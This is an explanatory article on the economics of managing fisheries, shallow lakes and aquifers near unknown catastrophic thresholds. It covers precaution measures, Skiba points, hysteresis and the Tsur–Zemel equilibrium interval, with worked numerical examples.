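# Optimal management near unknown catastrophic thresholds and regime shifts

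## The management problem without a catastrophe, and what counts as precaution

In environmental and resource economics, research on optimal management under unknown catastrophic thresholds concerns systems that can change abruptly when people use them too heavily, as when a fish population stops replenishing itself, a clear lake turns green with algae, or seawater enters a coastal aquifer. Using such a system harder brings gains today but risks a large and often lasting loss later, and the manager usually doesn't know where the danger begins. Since the 1970s economists have worked out how a manager who weighs present gains against future losses should act. They have found that a threat of catastrophe justifies more restraint in some cases, less in others, and sometimes no change. They measure these differences against the no-catastrophe benchmark, the policy that would be best in the same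 system if no abrupt event could happen.

### A fishery with no catastrophe

Every problem of this kind has a stock, or state, the slowly changing quantity being managed, and a control, which the manager chooses at each moment. In a fishery, the stock is the fish population and the control is the harvest. In an aquifer, the stock is groundwater, the control is pumping, and rain replenishes the stock as breeding does in a fishery. In a lake or the atmosphere, the stock is accumulated pollution and the control is emissions, so a low stock is the safe one.

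Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, worked with a fishery simple enough to solve by hand, and their numerical illustration makes a convenient benchmark. Let s be the stock as a share of the largest population the water can support. Natural growth per year is G(s) = s(1 − s), which is zero in an empty sea, zero again in a full one, and highest, at 0.25, when the sea is half full. The stock changes at the rate

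ds/dt = G(s) − h,

where h is the harvest. Each unit of fish earns a constant net price p. The manager discounts the future at a rate r, so revenue t years away counts for e^(−rt) times as much as revenue today, and the aim is to make the discounted sum of all revenue, ∫ e^(−rt) p h(t) dt, as large as possible.

A steady state is a stock at which harvest just equals growth, so that nothing changes from year to year. To find the best one, suppose the fishery starts at a stock s₀ and the manager fishes it down at once to some level s, then holds it there. The one-off catch earns p(s₀ − s). After that the harvest is G(s) every year for ever, and a perpetual income of pG(s) has a present value of pG(s)/r. The total is

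W(s) = p(s₀ − s) + pG(s)/r.

Leaving one more unit of fish in the water costs p now and adds pG′(s)/r later, where G′(s) is marginal growth, the extra growth per year that one more unit brings. At the best stock the two cancel, which gives

G′(s) = r.

The manager should let the stock build up as long as the extra growth from leaving one more fish in the sea is worth more than the interest on the money from selling it. Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, call this marginal growth the stock's "own rate of interest". The price of fish does not affect the decision, because it multiplies both the value of the growth and the interest.

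Here G′(s) = 1 − 2s, so a discount rate of r = 0.1 gives a steady stock of s = 0.45. The harvest there is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 a year, worth 2.475p in present value. Keeping the stock at 0.5 gives the largest sustainable harvest, 0.25 a year, worth 2.5p. Fishing down from 0.5 to 0.45 is worth more, because it earns 0.05p at once and the later harvests are still worth 2.475p, for a total of 2.525p. A higher discount rate lowers the steady stock further, to 0.40 at r = 0.2 and to zero at r = 1 or above.

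The value function V(s) is the present value of everything the fishery will earn from a stock s onwards under the best policy. It satisfies what control theorists call the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

rV(s) = max over h of { ph + V′(s)[G(s) − h] }.

The left side is the interest that a sum of V(s) would earn in a year. The right side is the year's revenue plus the change in the fishery's value as the stock changes. The slope V′(s) is the shadow price, the amount that one more fish in the water adds to the fishery's value. If p is above V′(s), the manager should fish as fast as possible; if p is below it, the manager should stop. For a depleted stock of 0.2, the best policy is to close the fishery for about 1.2 years, until the stock recovers to 0.45. V(0.2) is 2.20p and the shadow price is 1.37p, so a fish is worth 37 per cent more in the sea than landed.

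Clark and colleagues call such a policy drastic, and it rests on simplifying assumptions. Fish often become more expensive to catch as they grow scarce. When the model includes that cost, the best stock is above the level where G′(s) = r, because a larger stock also saves fuel and crew time. If owners can't resell their boats, the best long-run stock stays the same except in extreme cases, but the best path to it can be quite different. A manager may therefore keep more fish than the simple rule recommends just to lower costs, with no catastrophe in mind, so whether a larger stock counts as precaution depends on the benchmark it is compared with.

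### What can go wrong

A threshold is the stock level at which a system's behaviour changes abruptly. In a coastal aquifer, for example, seawater enters if pumping lowers the fresh groundwater too far. Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, use this case to distinguish two sorts of uncertainty. The level at which seawater enters may be a fixed property of the rock, uncertain only because the manager doesn't know it. Other events also depend on random factors such as weather or disease, so no survey of the rock could remove all the uncertainty.

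A regime shift is a lasting change in the rule by which the stock evolves. The standard example is a shallow lake that receives phosphorus from farms and sewage until it flips from clear and nutrient-poor to murky and nutrient-rich. Ren (2014), in *Essays on Natural Resources Management with Potential Regime Shift*, notes that restoring the clear water may require cutting phosphorus, over a long period, by much more than the increase that caused the flip. Ecologists call this hysteresis.

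A hazard rate, written λ, is the probability per unit of time that the event occurs, given that it hasn't occurred yet. Over a short interval Δt, the probability is about λΔt. If λ stays constant, the average wait is 1/λ, or twenty years for a hazard of 0.05 per year. Polasky and colleagues interpret 1/λ as a measure of the system's resilience. λ may depend on the stock. On a coral reef, for example, heavy harvests thin out the grazing fish, and a reef without grazers is more likely to become dominated by algae after the next bleaching.

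The post-event value is what the system is worth under the best management once the event has happened. Polasky and colleagues illustrate a regime shift in their fishery as a fall in the largest supportable population from 1 to 0.75. The rule G′(s) = r, applied to the growth function after the shift, gives a steady stock of about 0.34 and a harvest of 0.186 a year. If the shift happens when the stock is at its old steady level of 0.45, the fishery is then worth 1.97p, compared with 2.475p just before. If the event killed every fish, the post-event value would be zero.

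Real cases can lie between the two. The cod stock off Newfoundland collapsed in 1992. Ren reports that 40,000 people lost their jobs and that the local population fell by a tenth in the following decade. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (To, 2025) adds that the cod recovered modestly between 2005 and 2016 and have levelled off since, which fits a stock that has crossed a threshold and not crossed back.

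### Three ways to measure precaution

Precaution means managing more conservatively than the no-catastrophe benchmark. Economists have measured it by the stock, the control, or the state the manager expects in the next period, and it is easy to find cases that are precautionary by one measure but not by another.

Polasky and colleagues define precaution by the stock. A manager is precautionary if they keep the stock above the level at which G′(s) = r. Others define it by the harvest. To observes that writers on hazard rates call a reduced harvest precautionary because it makes tipping less likely. The manager in his own model knows exactly where the threshold lies, so To prefers to call a harvest below the standard one "austere". The benchmark fishery shows how the stock and harvest definitions can disagree. Suppose that the stock stands at 0.45 and that the manager closes the fishery until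 the stock reaches a higher level, then holds it there.

| Stock held | Harvest per year | Years closed | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (benchmark) | 0.2475 | 0 | 2.475p |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.20 | 2.450p |
| 0.55 | 0.2475 | 0.40 | 2.378p |
| 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0.61 | 2.259p |

The managers who keep the stock at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 are all cautious if caution is measured by stock size, but only the one at 0.60 takes a smaller long-run harvest than the benchmark manager. The manager at 0.50 harvests more than the benchmark, and the one at 0.55 harvests the same amount, so landings alone would not distinguish that manager from the benchmark. This happens because the stock grows fastest at an intermediate size. A University of Leicester text on harvesting makes the same point, noting that a large population and a depleted one can yield the same sustained catch, but the large one requires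 less effort.

The conflict mostly goes away if one compares harvests at the same stock. At a stock of 0.47, the benchmark manager catches the surplus at once, while a manager heading for 0.50 catches nothing. One paper defines an austere policy as one that never harvests more than the standard policy at any given stock and harvests less over some range of stocks. Anyone comparing harvests should therefore state whether the stock is held fixed.

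The last column of the table shows how much of the fishery's value is lost through caution when there is no risk of catastrophe. Holding the stock at 0.50 reduces the value by 1 per cent, and holding it at 0.60 reduces it by almost 9 per cent. The loss is small near the benchmark because value is nearly flat around its maximum, so even a slight threat can justify a slight departure.

For polluted lakes Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, measure precaution by expected pollution in the next period. Their lake carries over a fraction B of its phosphorus from one period to the next and receives a natural inflow, chance shocks and whatever people discharge. Beyond a threshold, phosphorus recycling within the lake adds a further fixed amount each period. Society gains k for each unit that it discharges and loses the square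 of the pollution stock. When the manager is sure which side of the threshold the lake will be on, the best plan aims at an expected stock of

(k/2)(1/δ − B),

where δ is the discount factor, the weight on next period's welfare relative to this period's. This target is the same on both sides of the threshold. The recycled phosphorus is simply one more inflow, and the manager makes room for it.

In an invented example, the pollution target is 1.0 and recycling adds 0.2 once a lake is past the threshold. If the lake is certain to stay clear, carry-over, natural inflow and discharge should add up to 1.0. If it is certain to be past the threshold, they should add up to 0.8, because recycling supplies the rest. The second manager has taken precaution if it is measured by discharge, which is 0.2 lower, but none if it is measured by expected pollution, which is the same in both lakes. Expected pollution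 seems the better measure here, since the second lake will be murky with or without the cut.

When it is uncertain whether pollution will cross the threshold, a smaller discharge lowers the chance of crossing, and expected pollution falls below the target. Brozović and Schlenker prove that if growing uncertainty about the threshold's location changes the best discharge, expected pollution changes in the same direction. So in their model, the two measures of precaution can differ on whether a manager is cautious at all, but not on whether more uncertainty makes the manager more cautious.

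### How the question arose

In environmental economics, the question goes back to Cropper's *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (1976). In her first model, society consumes nuclear energy, and producing it adds to a stock of radioactive pollution, which natural decay and clean-up spending reduce. The pollution is harmless up to a critical level, above which utility (a measure of well-being) drops to zero, as if consumption had stopped. The critical level varies at random from moment to moment, so the planner knows only the probability Λ(P) that a pollution stock P is harmless now, and maximises the discounted sum of Λ(P)U(C), where U(C) is the utility of consuming C.

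Cropper's model can have one steady state, several or none, whereas earlier pollution models, in which damage rises smoothly, have only one. Several are possible because, past the most likely value of the critical level, each further unit of pollution raises the chance of disaster by less than the unit before. A society that is already heavily polluted may gain too little from cleaning up to justify the effort, and the planner's best course then depends on the initial level of pollution. A steady state always exists if pollution also does ordinary harm below the critical level.

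Her second model is about a mineral in unknown supply, where the catastrophe is running out permanently. With a known reserve, the best plan extracts less each year. With an unknown one, the planner has a reason to delay extraction, because mining less now postpones possible exhaustion, so extraction under the best plan falls more slowly or even rises. Cropper shows that this need not help later generations. If the chance that the next unit will exhaust the reserve stays the same however much society has already mined, the best plan for a common class of utility functions extracts a constant amount every year, and any finite reserve runs out faster than it would if its size were known.

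The critical pollution level changes at random, so no level ever proves safe, whereas the size of the mineral deposit is fixed but unknown to the planner. Later work made this difference between the two models central.

Before Cropper, Kamien and Schwartz had published a mathematically similar model of machine failure in 1971, and Kemp had studied how to consume a stock of unknown size. In the 1980s William Reed converted the random problem into a deterministic one that standard control theory can solve, and applied the method to forests that may burn and fisheries that may collapse. In the 1990s Clarke and Reed modeled pollution, Tsur and Zemel modeled groundwater and global warming, and Gjerde and co-authors modeled climate policy. In these models the event destroys the stock or suddenly reduces its value. Ecologists, meanwhile, described systems that survive the event but then follow a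 less productive growth function. Polasky and colleagues compared the two kinds of damage in a four-case analysis and found that the recommended policy can depend on which kind is assumed.

Tsur and Zemel (2021), in *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats*, survey the literature that followed. They classify catastrophes by the uncertain conditions that trigger them, the dynamics afterwards and the form of the damage, and find that each strongly affects the best response. The dynamics and the damage both enter the post-event value, so they can be grouped together as what follows the event. The trigger matters because a manager who faces a fixed threshold at an unknown location can be safe by keeping the state where it is, which turns the benchmark's single steady state into an interval of them, while a manager who faces a random strike is never safe. What follows the event matters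 because the owner of a fishery that may soon be worth nothing has a reason to catch the fish now. It also matters greatly whether the manager sees signs of danger before reaching the threshold or whether the first sign is the collapse itself.

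## Shallow lakes: when the best policy depends on where the system starts

Cropper found that when a society faces a random danger, the best policy may be to clean up or to keep polluting, depending on how much pollution it starts with. The same can be true of a shallow lake even when nothing is random and the planner knows exactly how the lake behaves. Ecologists and economists studied this case closely between 1999 and 2003, and their results show which complications come from tipping itself rather than from not knowing where the tipping point is.

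### How a lake turns turbid

Wagener (2013), in *Shallow lake economics run deep*, describes the chain of events. In a clear lake up to about three metres deep, water plants can grow all over the bed. Rain washes fertiliser off the fields, algae multiply, and the plants lose their light and die. The tiny animals that eat algae then lose their hiding places, and fish eat them. The mud, which the plants used to hold down, stirs up more easily, and the algae grow faster still. The usual model puts this whole chain into the last term of one equation:

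dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²).

The stock x is the phosphorus in the lake's algae, and the control a is the phosphorus that farms and towns discharge. The lake loses phosphorus at the rate bx because some sinks, some flows out and some goes into other plants. The last term is the rate of recycling within the lake. It is close to zero in clean water, reaches half its maximum at x = 1 and levels off at 1 in very dirty water.

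In a steady state the discharge equals the net loss, so a = g(x), where g(x) = bx − x²/(1 + x²). Whether the lake can tip depends on the slope of this curve,

g′(x) = b − 2x/(1 + x²)².

The fraction is largest at x = 0.58, where it equals 3√3/8, or about 0.65. If b is above that value, the curve always rises. A small increase in discharge then raises phosphorus slightly, and reversing the increase returns the lake to its earlier state. If b is lower, the curve rises, falls and rises again. On the falling stretch, extra phosphorus adds more to recycling than to losses, so the steady states there are unstable. Under a fixed discharge, the lake moves away from them to one of the rising stretches, clear or turbid.

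When b = 0.6, the slope is zero at x = 0.41 and x = 0.79. As the discharge increases slowly from zero, phosphorus rises gradually to 0.41, which corresponds to a discharge of 0.1021. Any further increase tips the lake, and phosphorus climbs to about 1.02. To clear the water again, the town must cut its discharge below 0.0897, at which point phosphorus drops from 0.79 to 0.24. The gap between these two discharge thresholds is the lake's hysteresis.

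For b of 0.5 or less, there is no way back. A lake with no discharge at all can rest at a positive phosphorus level if b = x/(1 + x²), and that fraction never exceeds 0.5. The critical discharges for several values of b follow from the same equations:

| Loss rate b | Turns turbid above | Clears below | Cut needed to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.067 | never | no cut is enough |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 | 73% |
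| 0.55 | 0.083 | 0.047 | 43% |
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 12% |
| above 0.65 | does not tip | – | – |

In *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999) sorted polluted lakes into the same three kinds and called them irreversible, hysteretic and reversible. Such a lake follows the same equation before and after it tips, and its two regimes are two sets of steady states of that equation. In the fishery of Polasky and colleagues, by contrast, the growth function changes permanently.

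Lakes can be slow to recover in practice. According to the Resilience Alliance, a new treatment plant cut the phosphorus entering Shagawa Lake in Minnesota from outside by 80 per cent from 1973, but the lake had still not recovered by 1981 because its sediment kept releasing phosphorus. This doesn't prove that the lake has two steady states, since a lake with only one would also clear slowly while its sediment released stored phosphorus. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* reports Carpenter's view that lakes fed by over-fertilised soil won't recover without substantial changes in soil management. In the model, this means the planner can't quickly reduce a, whatever the value of b.

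### The best discharge when the tipping point is known

Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, which a journal published in 2003, gave the planner a simple aim: to make

∫ e^(−rt) [ln a − cx²] dt

as large as possible. The logarithm stands for farming, which gains from being able to discharge more, though each further unit adds less. The term cx² stands for the harm to anglers, swimmers and water companies, and c is the weight that society gives to it.

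One more unit of discharge brings a benefit of 1/a today. The cost comes later. An extra unit of phosphorus does harm of 2cx a year, it fades at the rate g′(x), and the planner discounts at the rate r, so the harm adds up to 2cx/(r + g′(x)). In the best steady state the two are equal:

1/a = 2cx/(r + g′(x)), with a = g(x).

For b = 0.6, c = 1 and no discounting, the solution is x = 0.33 and a = 0.0997. The lake tips at a = 0.1021, so the planner discharges only 2.4 per cent less than the critical amount. With a discount rate of r = 0.03, the best steady state moves to x = 0.353 and a = 0.1010, and the margin falls to 1.1 per cent. Mäler and colleagues remark that a small mistake could tip the lake, and Wagener warns that small shocks missing from the planner's model could do the same. The planner goes this close because the model has no mistakes or shocks. Just below the tipping point, the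 harm from extra discharge rises without limit. In the undiscounted problem, this keeps a perfectly informed planner below the tipping point, but only by a small margin.

### Where the best plan jumps

With c = 1 and r = 0.03, the b = 0.6 lake has one steady state that satisfies the condition, and the planner steers the lake there from any start, even if it begins turbid. Once r passes about 0.1, three steady states satisfy the condition. Lowering the weight c has a similar effect. This happens because the rate at which extra phosphorus fades, g′(x), is lowest at middling pollution and recovers in very dirty water. One more unit therefore does great lasting harm to a moderately polluted lake but less to a turbid one, where the benefit of a high discharge can again balance the harm.

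Wagener works through an example with b = 0.55, c = 0.5 and r = 0.03. It has a clear steady state at x = 0.35 with a discharge of 0.08, and a turbid one at x = 1.76 with a discharge of 0.21. A third solution lies between them at x = 0.93, but no optimal plan leads to it. The clear steady state is slightly beyond the tipping point, at x = 0.345 compared with 0.344. A planner who discounts the future can accept a steady state where extra phosphorus slowly grows, provided that it grows at less than the discount rate. The planner must keep adjusting the discharge to hold the lake there, because under a fixed discharge it would eventually drift away.

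From any starting level between 0.58 and 1.21, the planner has candidate plans leading to both a clean and a polluted lake. At one level in that range, called a Skiba point or indifference point, the best clean-up plan and the best pollution plan are worth the same. Wagener puts it at about 0.85, and solving the equations numerically gives 0.83. Just below this level, the planner allows a discharge of only 0.022 and raises it gradually as the water clears. Just above it, the planner allows 0.143, more than six times as much, and the lake fills up with phosphorus.

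A compromise would be worse than either. Holding the lake at 0.83 takes a discharge of 0.0486. To compare the plans, apply the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation from the fishery to the lake, where the slope of the value function is −1/a:

rV(x) = ln a − cx² − 1 + g(x)/a.

For a given lake state x, the expression ln a + g(x)/a is smallest when a = g(x), the discharge that keeps the lake unchanged. Starting with a higher or lower discharge is therefore better. At the Skiba point, keeping the lake unchanged forever is worse than either plan by as much as losing a third of the discharge in every future year, because it combines a murky lake with a tight limit on the farmers.

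The same equation helps to show why there is just one such point. At x = 0.58, the only plan that leads to the turbid state starts with the phosphorus level stationary, so the clean-up plan must be better. At x = 1.21, the only clean-up plan starts with the level stationary, so it is worse. In between, the pollution plan's advantage grows steadily with x, because an extra unit of phosphorus lowers a plan's value by 1/a, and a is much lower at the start of the clean-up plan. The advantage therefore passes through zero once. At that level the value function has a kink, with a slope of about −46 on the left and −7 on the right, and the best discharge jumps.

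Skiba points are named after A. K. Skiba, who in 1978 studied an economy in which the returns to extra capital first rise and then fall. A country below the critical amount of capital does best to run its capital down, and a country above it does best to build more. Brock and Starrett's *Managing Systems with Non-convex Positive Feedback* (2003) characterised the possible steady states of the optimally managed lake. Wagener's *Skiba points and heteroclinic bifurcations, with applications to the shallow lake system* (2003) mapped the parameter values for which Skiba points occur. For some values the optimally managed lake becomes clear from every starting point, for others it becomes turbid from every starting point, and for the rest a critical level separates the starting points that lead to each state.

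In the last class, the best discharge doesn't always jump. At high discount rates, the critical level can be a steady state that nearby lakes move away from. A planner who starts close to it holds the discharge near that level for a long time before steering one way or the other. At low discount rates, the planner wants to leave the middle quickly and chooses a direction at once.

Until recently, most of this work assumed that a best plan exists. There were technical reasons to doubt this, since the planner can choose any positive discharge, however large, and the value function may have a kink. Koutsimpela and Loulakis (2024), in *Optimal control, viscosity approximation and Arrhenius Law for the shallow lake problem*, proved that a best plan exists for all parameter values.

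### When a turbid lake is the right answer

Deliberately polluting a clear lake can be optimal in this model. Suppose b = 0.6, c = 0.35, and the planner chooses one constant discharge forever, without discounting. The best clear lake has x = 0.37 and a discharge of 0.102, and the best turbid lake has x = 1.80 and a discharge of 0.316. Raising the discharge 3.1-fold adds ln 3.1, or 1.13, to annual welfare, and the dirtier water subtracts 0.35 × (1.80² − 0.37²), or 1.09, so the turbid lake is slightly better. Mäler and colleagues find that the turbid lake is better for any c up to about 0.36, while at c = 1 the clear lake is clearly better.

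It can be optimal to leave a lake turbid even when the clear state gives higher welfare. In Wagener's example, the clear steady state yields welfare of −2.54 a year and the turbid one −3.10 (both are negative only because the logarithm of a small discharge is negative). The difference is worth as much as 74 per cent more discharge every year, yet the optimal policy from any start above the Skiba point still leads to the turbid state. Bringing phosphorus down from 0.83 to 0.47 takes about 13 years, if the model's unit of time is a year, and during that time farmers are limited to a discharge of between 0.022 and 0.055, compared with 0.21 in the turbid state. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the later benefit doesn't make up for those years of low discharge. A planner who didn't discount would clean the lake from any starting point, because b is above 0.5 and the turbid state is therefore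 reversible.

If a lake can recover, its starting point matters in the long run only because the planner discounts the future. But if b is 0.5 or less, the lake is irreversible, and even the most patient planner can't undo the tipping by cutting the discharge. Only a change in the lake itself, such as releasing other fish, could bring the clear water back.

The discount rate r and the weight c largely substitute for one another. *Bifurcations of optimal vector fields in the shallow lake model* (Kiseleva and Wagener, 2009) shows that in the limit, a rise in the discount rate has the same effect as a proportional fall in c. This is plausible from the steady-state condition. When r is much larger than g′(x), the cost of a unit of phosphorus is close to 2cx/r, which depends on c and r only through their ratio. Neither r nor c is a physical property of the lake. Wagener notes that the Netherlands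 long used a standard discount rate of 7 per cent and later replaced it with 2.5 per cent plus a supplement that depends on the project. A change of that size can affect whether a lake is worth saving. The weight c also depends on who decides, because communities that share a lake and each ignore the others' losses behave like a single planner with a smaller c.

The result also depends on the two functions in the planner's objective. With a logarithm, a discharge of zero is infinitely bad, so the planner can never stop discharging for a few years, and the model may overstate the loss from cleaning up. A lake that is already green can hardly get much worse for a swimmer, but the harm cx² grows without limit, which makes the turbid state less attractive in the model. These simplifications have opposite effects on the choice between the two states, so the critical value of 0.36 for c applies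 to this model and is not an estimate for any actual lake.

The equation also treats the phosphorus in the sediment as fixed. *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2025) reports results for a lake in which sediment phosphorus changes too. When it starts high, the planner can be indifferent between two paths to the same clear state. Starting points where this happens are called weak Skiba points. The best path still depends on where the lake starts, but the final state does not.

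### What random shocks do to a Skiba point

Weather makes a lake's losses vary from year to year, which economists model as random shocks proportional to x, with size σ. With these shocks, the planner's value function no longer has a kink, and the best discharge changes steeply but smoothly where it used to jump. Grass, Kiseleva and Wagener (2015), in *Small-noise asymptotics of Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations and bifurcations of stochastic optimal control problems*, replaced the Skiba point with a "regime switching threshold", roughly the level between the clear and turbid states at which the managed lake spends the least time. A lake on one side of the threshold tends to stay there, but a run of bad or good years eventually carries it across. The starting point therefore affects the next years or decades but not the very long run, in which the lake moves back and forth between clear and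 turbid.

Koutsimpela and Loulakis (2023), in *On the optimally controlled stochastic shallow lake*, computed the best policy for larger shocks than the earlier approximations could handle, using b = 0.65, c = 0.5 and r = 0.03. This b is just above the limit for hysteresis, so the lake wouldn't tip under a fixed discharge, but the optimally managed lake still has a Skiba point when there are no shocks. A steep response to pollution is enough to create one when the planner is impatient and cares little about clean water. With small shocks, the managed lake is turbid most of the time. With larger shocks, it spends more time in cleaner water, but extremely polluted spells also become more likely. This is partly because the shocks are proportional to the stock, which lowers its typical level and stretches out its upper tail, so the result might not hold for other kinds of shock.

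How long a managed lake stays clear depends very strongly on σ. Koutsimpela and Loulakis proved in 2024 that, under suitable assumptions, the average time before the lake turns turbid follows a law that Arrhenius formulated for chemical reactions. When σ is small, the logarithm of this time is inversely proportional to σ². Halving σ multiplies the logarithm by four, so an average of 100 years would become something like 100 million. In their earlier simulations at σ = 0.08, the times until a clear lake turned turbid closely fitted an exponential distribution. A lake that has been clear for fifty years is then as likely to turn turbid in the next year as one that cleared recently. The lake behaves as if it faced a constant hazard rate, even though the planner knows every number in the equation.

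## A fixed threshold at an unknown level

Unlike the planner of a shallow lake, a town that pumps water from a coastal aquifer usually doesn't know how low the stock can fall before salt water enters. The unknown-threshold formulation treats this level as fixed, so any level that the aquifer has already reached without harm must be safe. Tsur and Zemel call salt water intrusion of this kind "endogenous" because only the manager's decisions can bring it about.

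Cropper's mineral deposit of unknown size is an early case of a fixed threshold at an unknown level. Any use of a mineral brings exhaustion closer, but a town that pumps groundwater no faster than rain replaces it can continue indefinitely without risk. In *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management* (1994; journal version 1995), Tsur and Zemel found that a town should limit its pumping to this rate when the groundwater stock is anywhere within a certain range.

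### The aquifer

Let S be the stock of groundwater. The recharge R(S) is the rate at which water flows in. It is zero when the aquifer is full and rises as the stock falls. The town extracts water at a rate g, so the stock changes at the rate

dS/dt = R(S) − g.

Consuming g brings a benefit Y(g), and each further unit adds less than the one before. Pumping costs C(S) per unit, which is higher when the stock is low because the water has further to rise. A town that pumps exactly the recharge keeps the stock where it is, and at a discount rate r this is worth

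W(S) = [Y(R(S)) − C(S)R(S)]/r.

To find the no-catastrophe benchmark, suppose that the town pumps one unit more than the recharge, once, and then holds the stock at the slightly lower level. It gains the net benefit of that unit today, and the value of holding the stock changes by W′(S). The net gain is

L(S) = Y′(R(S)) − C(S) − W′(S).

When L is positive, it pays to draw the stock down, and when L is negative, it pays to let the aquifer refill. Under Tsur and Zemel's assumptions, L changes sign at a single stock, Ŝ, and a town that faces no threat goes there from any starting point. (Their 1994 paper uses r times this L, and their later restatement uses the same quantity with a minus sign.)

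### A threshold that the town knows

Suppose the town knows that salt water enters at the level X. If X is below Ŝ, the threshold makes no difference, because the town would never draw the water down that far. If X is above Ŝ, the town should draw the water down towards X and stop there. Going further would bring a little extra water but end an income worth W(X) that the town could have kept forever.

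Tsur and Zemel (2002), in *Endangered aquifers*, also considered a town that can drive the salt water back at a one-off cost ψ, after which it must not let the stock fall any further. Crossing the threshold leaves the town with W(X) − ψ, while stopping before it leaves the town with W(X), so the town stops drawing down the stock however small or large ψ is. The plan is precautionary by stock, because the stock is higher than on the benchmark path at every later moment, and by control, because the town pumps less at any given stock.

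This result assumes that the event gives the town no new freedom. In Tsur and Zemel's *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation* (1994), it does. Their opening case is the Tellico dam in Tennessee, which was almost complete in 1973 when a zoologist found an unknown fish, the snail darter, in the river that it would flood. In their model, farmers divert water from a river, and a species dies out if the level falls below X. Society then pays a penalty ψ, but it no longer has a reason to keep the river high and can draw it down to Ŝ. Let V_P(X) be the value of using the river with no species to protect. Crossing a known threshold then pays if

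ψ < V_P(X) − W(X).

Tsur and Zemel call the right-hand side the implicit penalty. It grows with X, so a species that needs more water survives only if society puts a higher price on losing it. (The snail darter survived the dam, because biologists later found it in other rivers.)

### The risk of one more unit

Now suppose that the town doesn't know X. It has a prior, a probability distribution that describes its beliefs. F(S) is the probability that the threshold lies below S, and f(S) is the corresponding density. If the aquifer was unharmed at the starting stock S₀, and the stock has fallen steadily to S since then, the probability that it is still unharmed is F(S)/F(S₀). The hazard rate is therefore

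[f(S)/F(S)] × [g − R(S)].

The ratio f/F is the risk per unit of drawdown, and g − R(S) is the rate of drawdown. A town that pumps only as much as the recharge faces no hazard.

Suppose a town thinks that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and that its stock has fallen to 80 without harm. The threshold must then be between 0 and 80, so the next unit of decline carries a risk of 1 in 80. If the town pumps two units a year more than the recharge, the hazard is 2.5 per cent a year. If the stock reaches 40 safely and the town keeps pumping at the same rate, the hazard rises to 5 per cent a year, because the threshold must now be in a range half as wide. But the chance of crossing it before the stock reaches 30 has fallen from 62.5 to 25 per cent, because the town has ruled out every level above 40.

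### Why the best path never turns back

Because of recharge, a town can draw the water down and let it rise again, so it might plan to explore a low level and then retreat. Tsur and Zemel prove that the town gains nothing by doing this. Suppose a plan lowers the stock through 60 to 50, then raises it back past 60. When the stock returns to 60, the town chooses to keep going up rather than repeat the dip, even though the dip is now safe because the aquifer has already been at 50. If the dip isn't worth taking when it is safe, it wasn't worth taking the first time, when it was risky.

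The best plan also cannot raise the stock and then lower it. The town learns nothing about the threshold while the stock rises, so when the stock returns to an earlier level, the town faces the same problem as before and has no reason to decide differently. Occasionally two plans are equally good, and one that changes direction may then be among the best, but some plan that moves the stock in only one direction always does just as well.

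Survival doesn't change the town's plan. A town that reaches a stock of 40 unharmed has learned that the threshold is lower, but it wrote the part of its plan below 40 for exactly that case. The risk per unit at 40 is f(40)/F(40), wherever the town began and however long it took to get there. A plan fixed at the outset is therefore as good as one that the town can revise. The town can respond to unpredictable changes in costs, demand and rainfall as they occur. It gets no warning of the catastrophe, and responding afterwards is too late, so it must allow for the whole expected loss in advance.

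### The zone of staying put

Suppose the stock is above Ŝ, and the town considers drawing it down by one more unit. The gain is L(S), as in the benchmark. The cost is a probability f(S)/F(S) of losing the aquifer, which is worth W(S) if the town simply stays put. Drawing down pays only if

L(S) > [f(S)/F(S)] × W(S).

Close to Ŝ, the gain is almost zero but the expected loss isn't, so the town shouldn't lower the stock further. It shouldn't let the stock rise either, because L is positive and refilling means giving up water that is worth more now than later. The best policy is to pump exactly the recharge forever. This holds throughout an equilibrium interval, which runs from Ŝ up to the stock at which the two sides of the inequality are equal.

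The interval exists because only lowering the stock risks crossing the threshold. Without that risk, lowering the stock by one unit and raising it by one unit would have equal and opposite effects on the town's welfare, so there would be only one level at which neither change helped. The risk makes lowering the stock less attractive without affecting the value of raising it, so there is a range of levels at which neither change helps.

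A town that starts above the interval draws its aquifer down towards the upper edge. Its pumping exceeds the recharge by less and less, so the stock approaches the edge but never reaches it. Salt water arrives on the way down if the threshold lies above the edge; otherwise the town is safe but never finds out. A town that starts below Ŝ lets its aquifer refill to Ŝ and takes no precaution, by stock or by control, because a rising stock can't cross the threshold. For some priors, the two sides of the inequality are equal at several stocks, so there can be more than one such interval.

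### A worked example

Tsur and Zemel's 1994 paper on groundwater ends with an example that one can solve by hand. The unit cost of pumping is constant, the benefit is quadratic, and the recharge is m times the distance q between the stock and a full aquifer. The benchmark stock is one unit below full, the discount rate equals m, and f/F is 2 at every stock. If staying at the benchmark stock for ever is worth 1, staying at a distance q is worth 2q − q². The gain from one more unit of drawdown is 4(1 − q), and the expected loss is 2(2q − q²). They are equal when

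q² − 4q + 2 = 0,

so q = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Without a threat, a town with a full aquifer would draw it down by a distance of 1. With the threat, it plans to stop at 0.59, and the last 41 per cent of the range becomes a zone of staying put.

At the upper edge of the zone, the town pumps 41 per cent less water each year than it would at the benchmark, but its yearly net benefit is only 17 per cent lower because the water it gives up is the least valuable. To reach the benchmark benefit, it would have to accept a 56 per cent chance of losing the aquifer.

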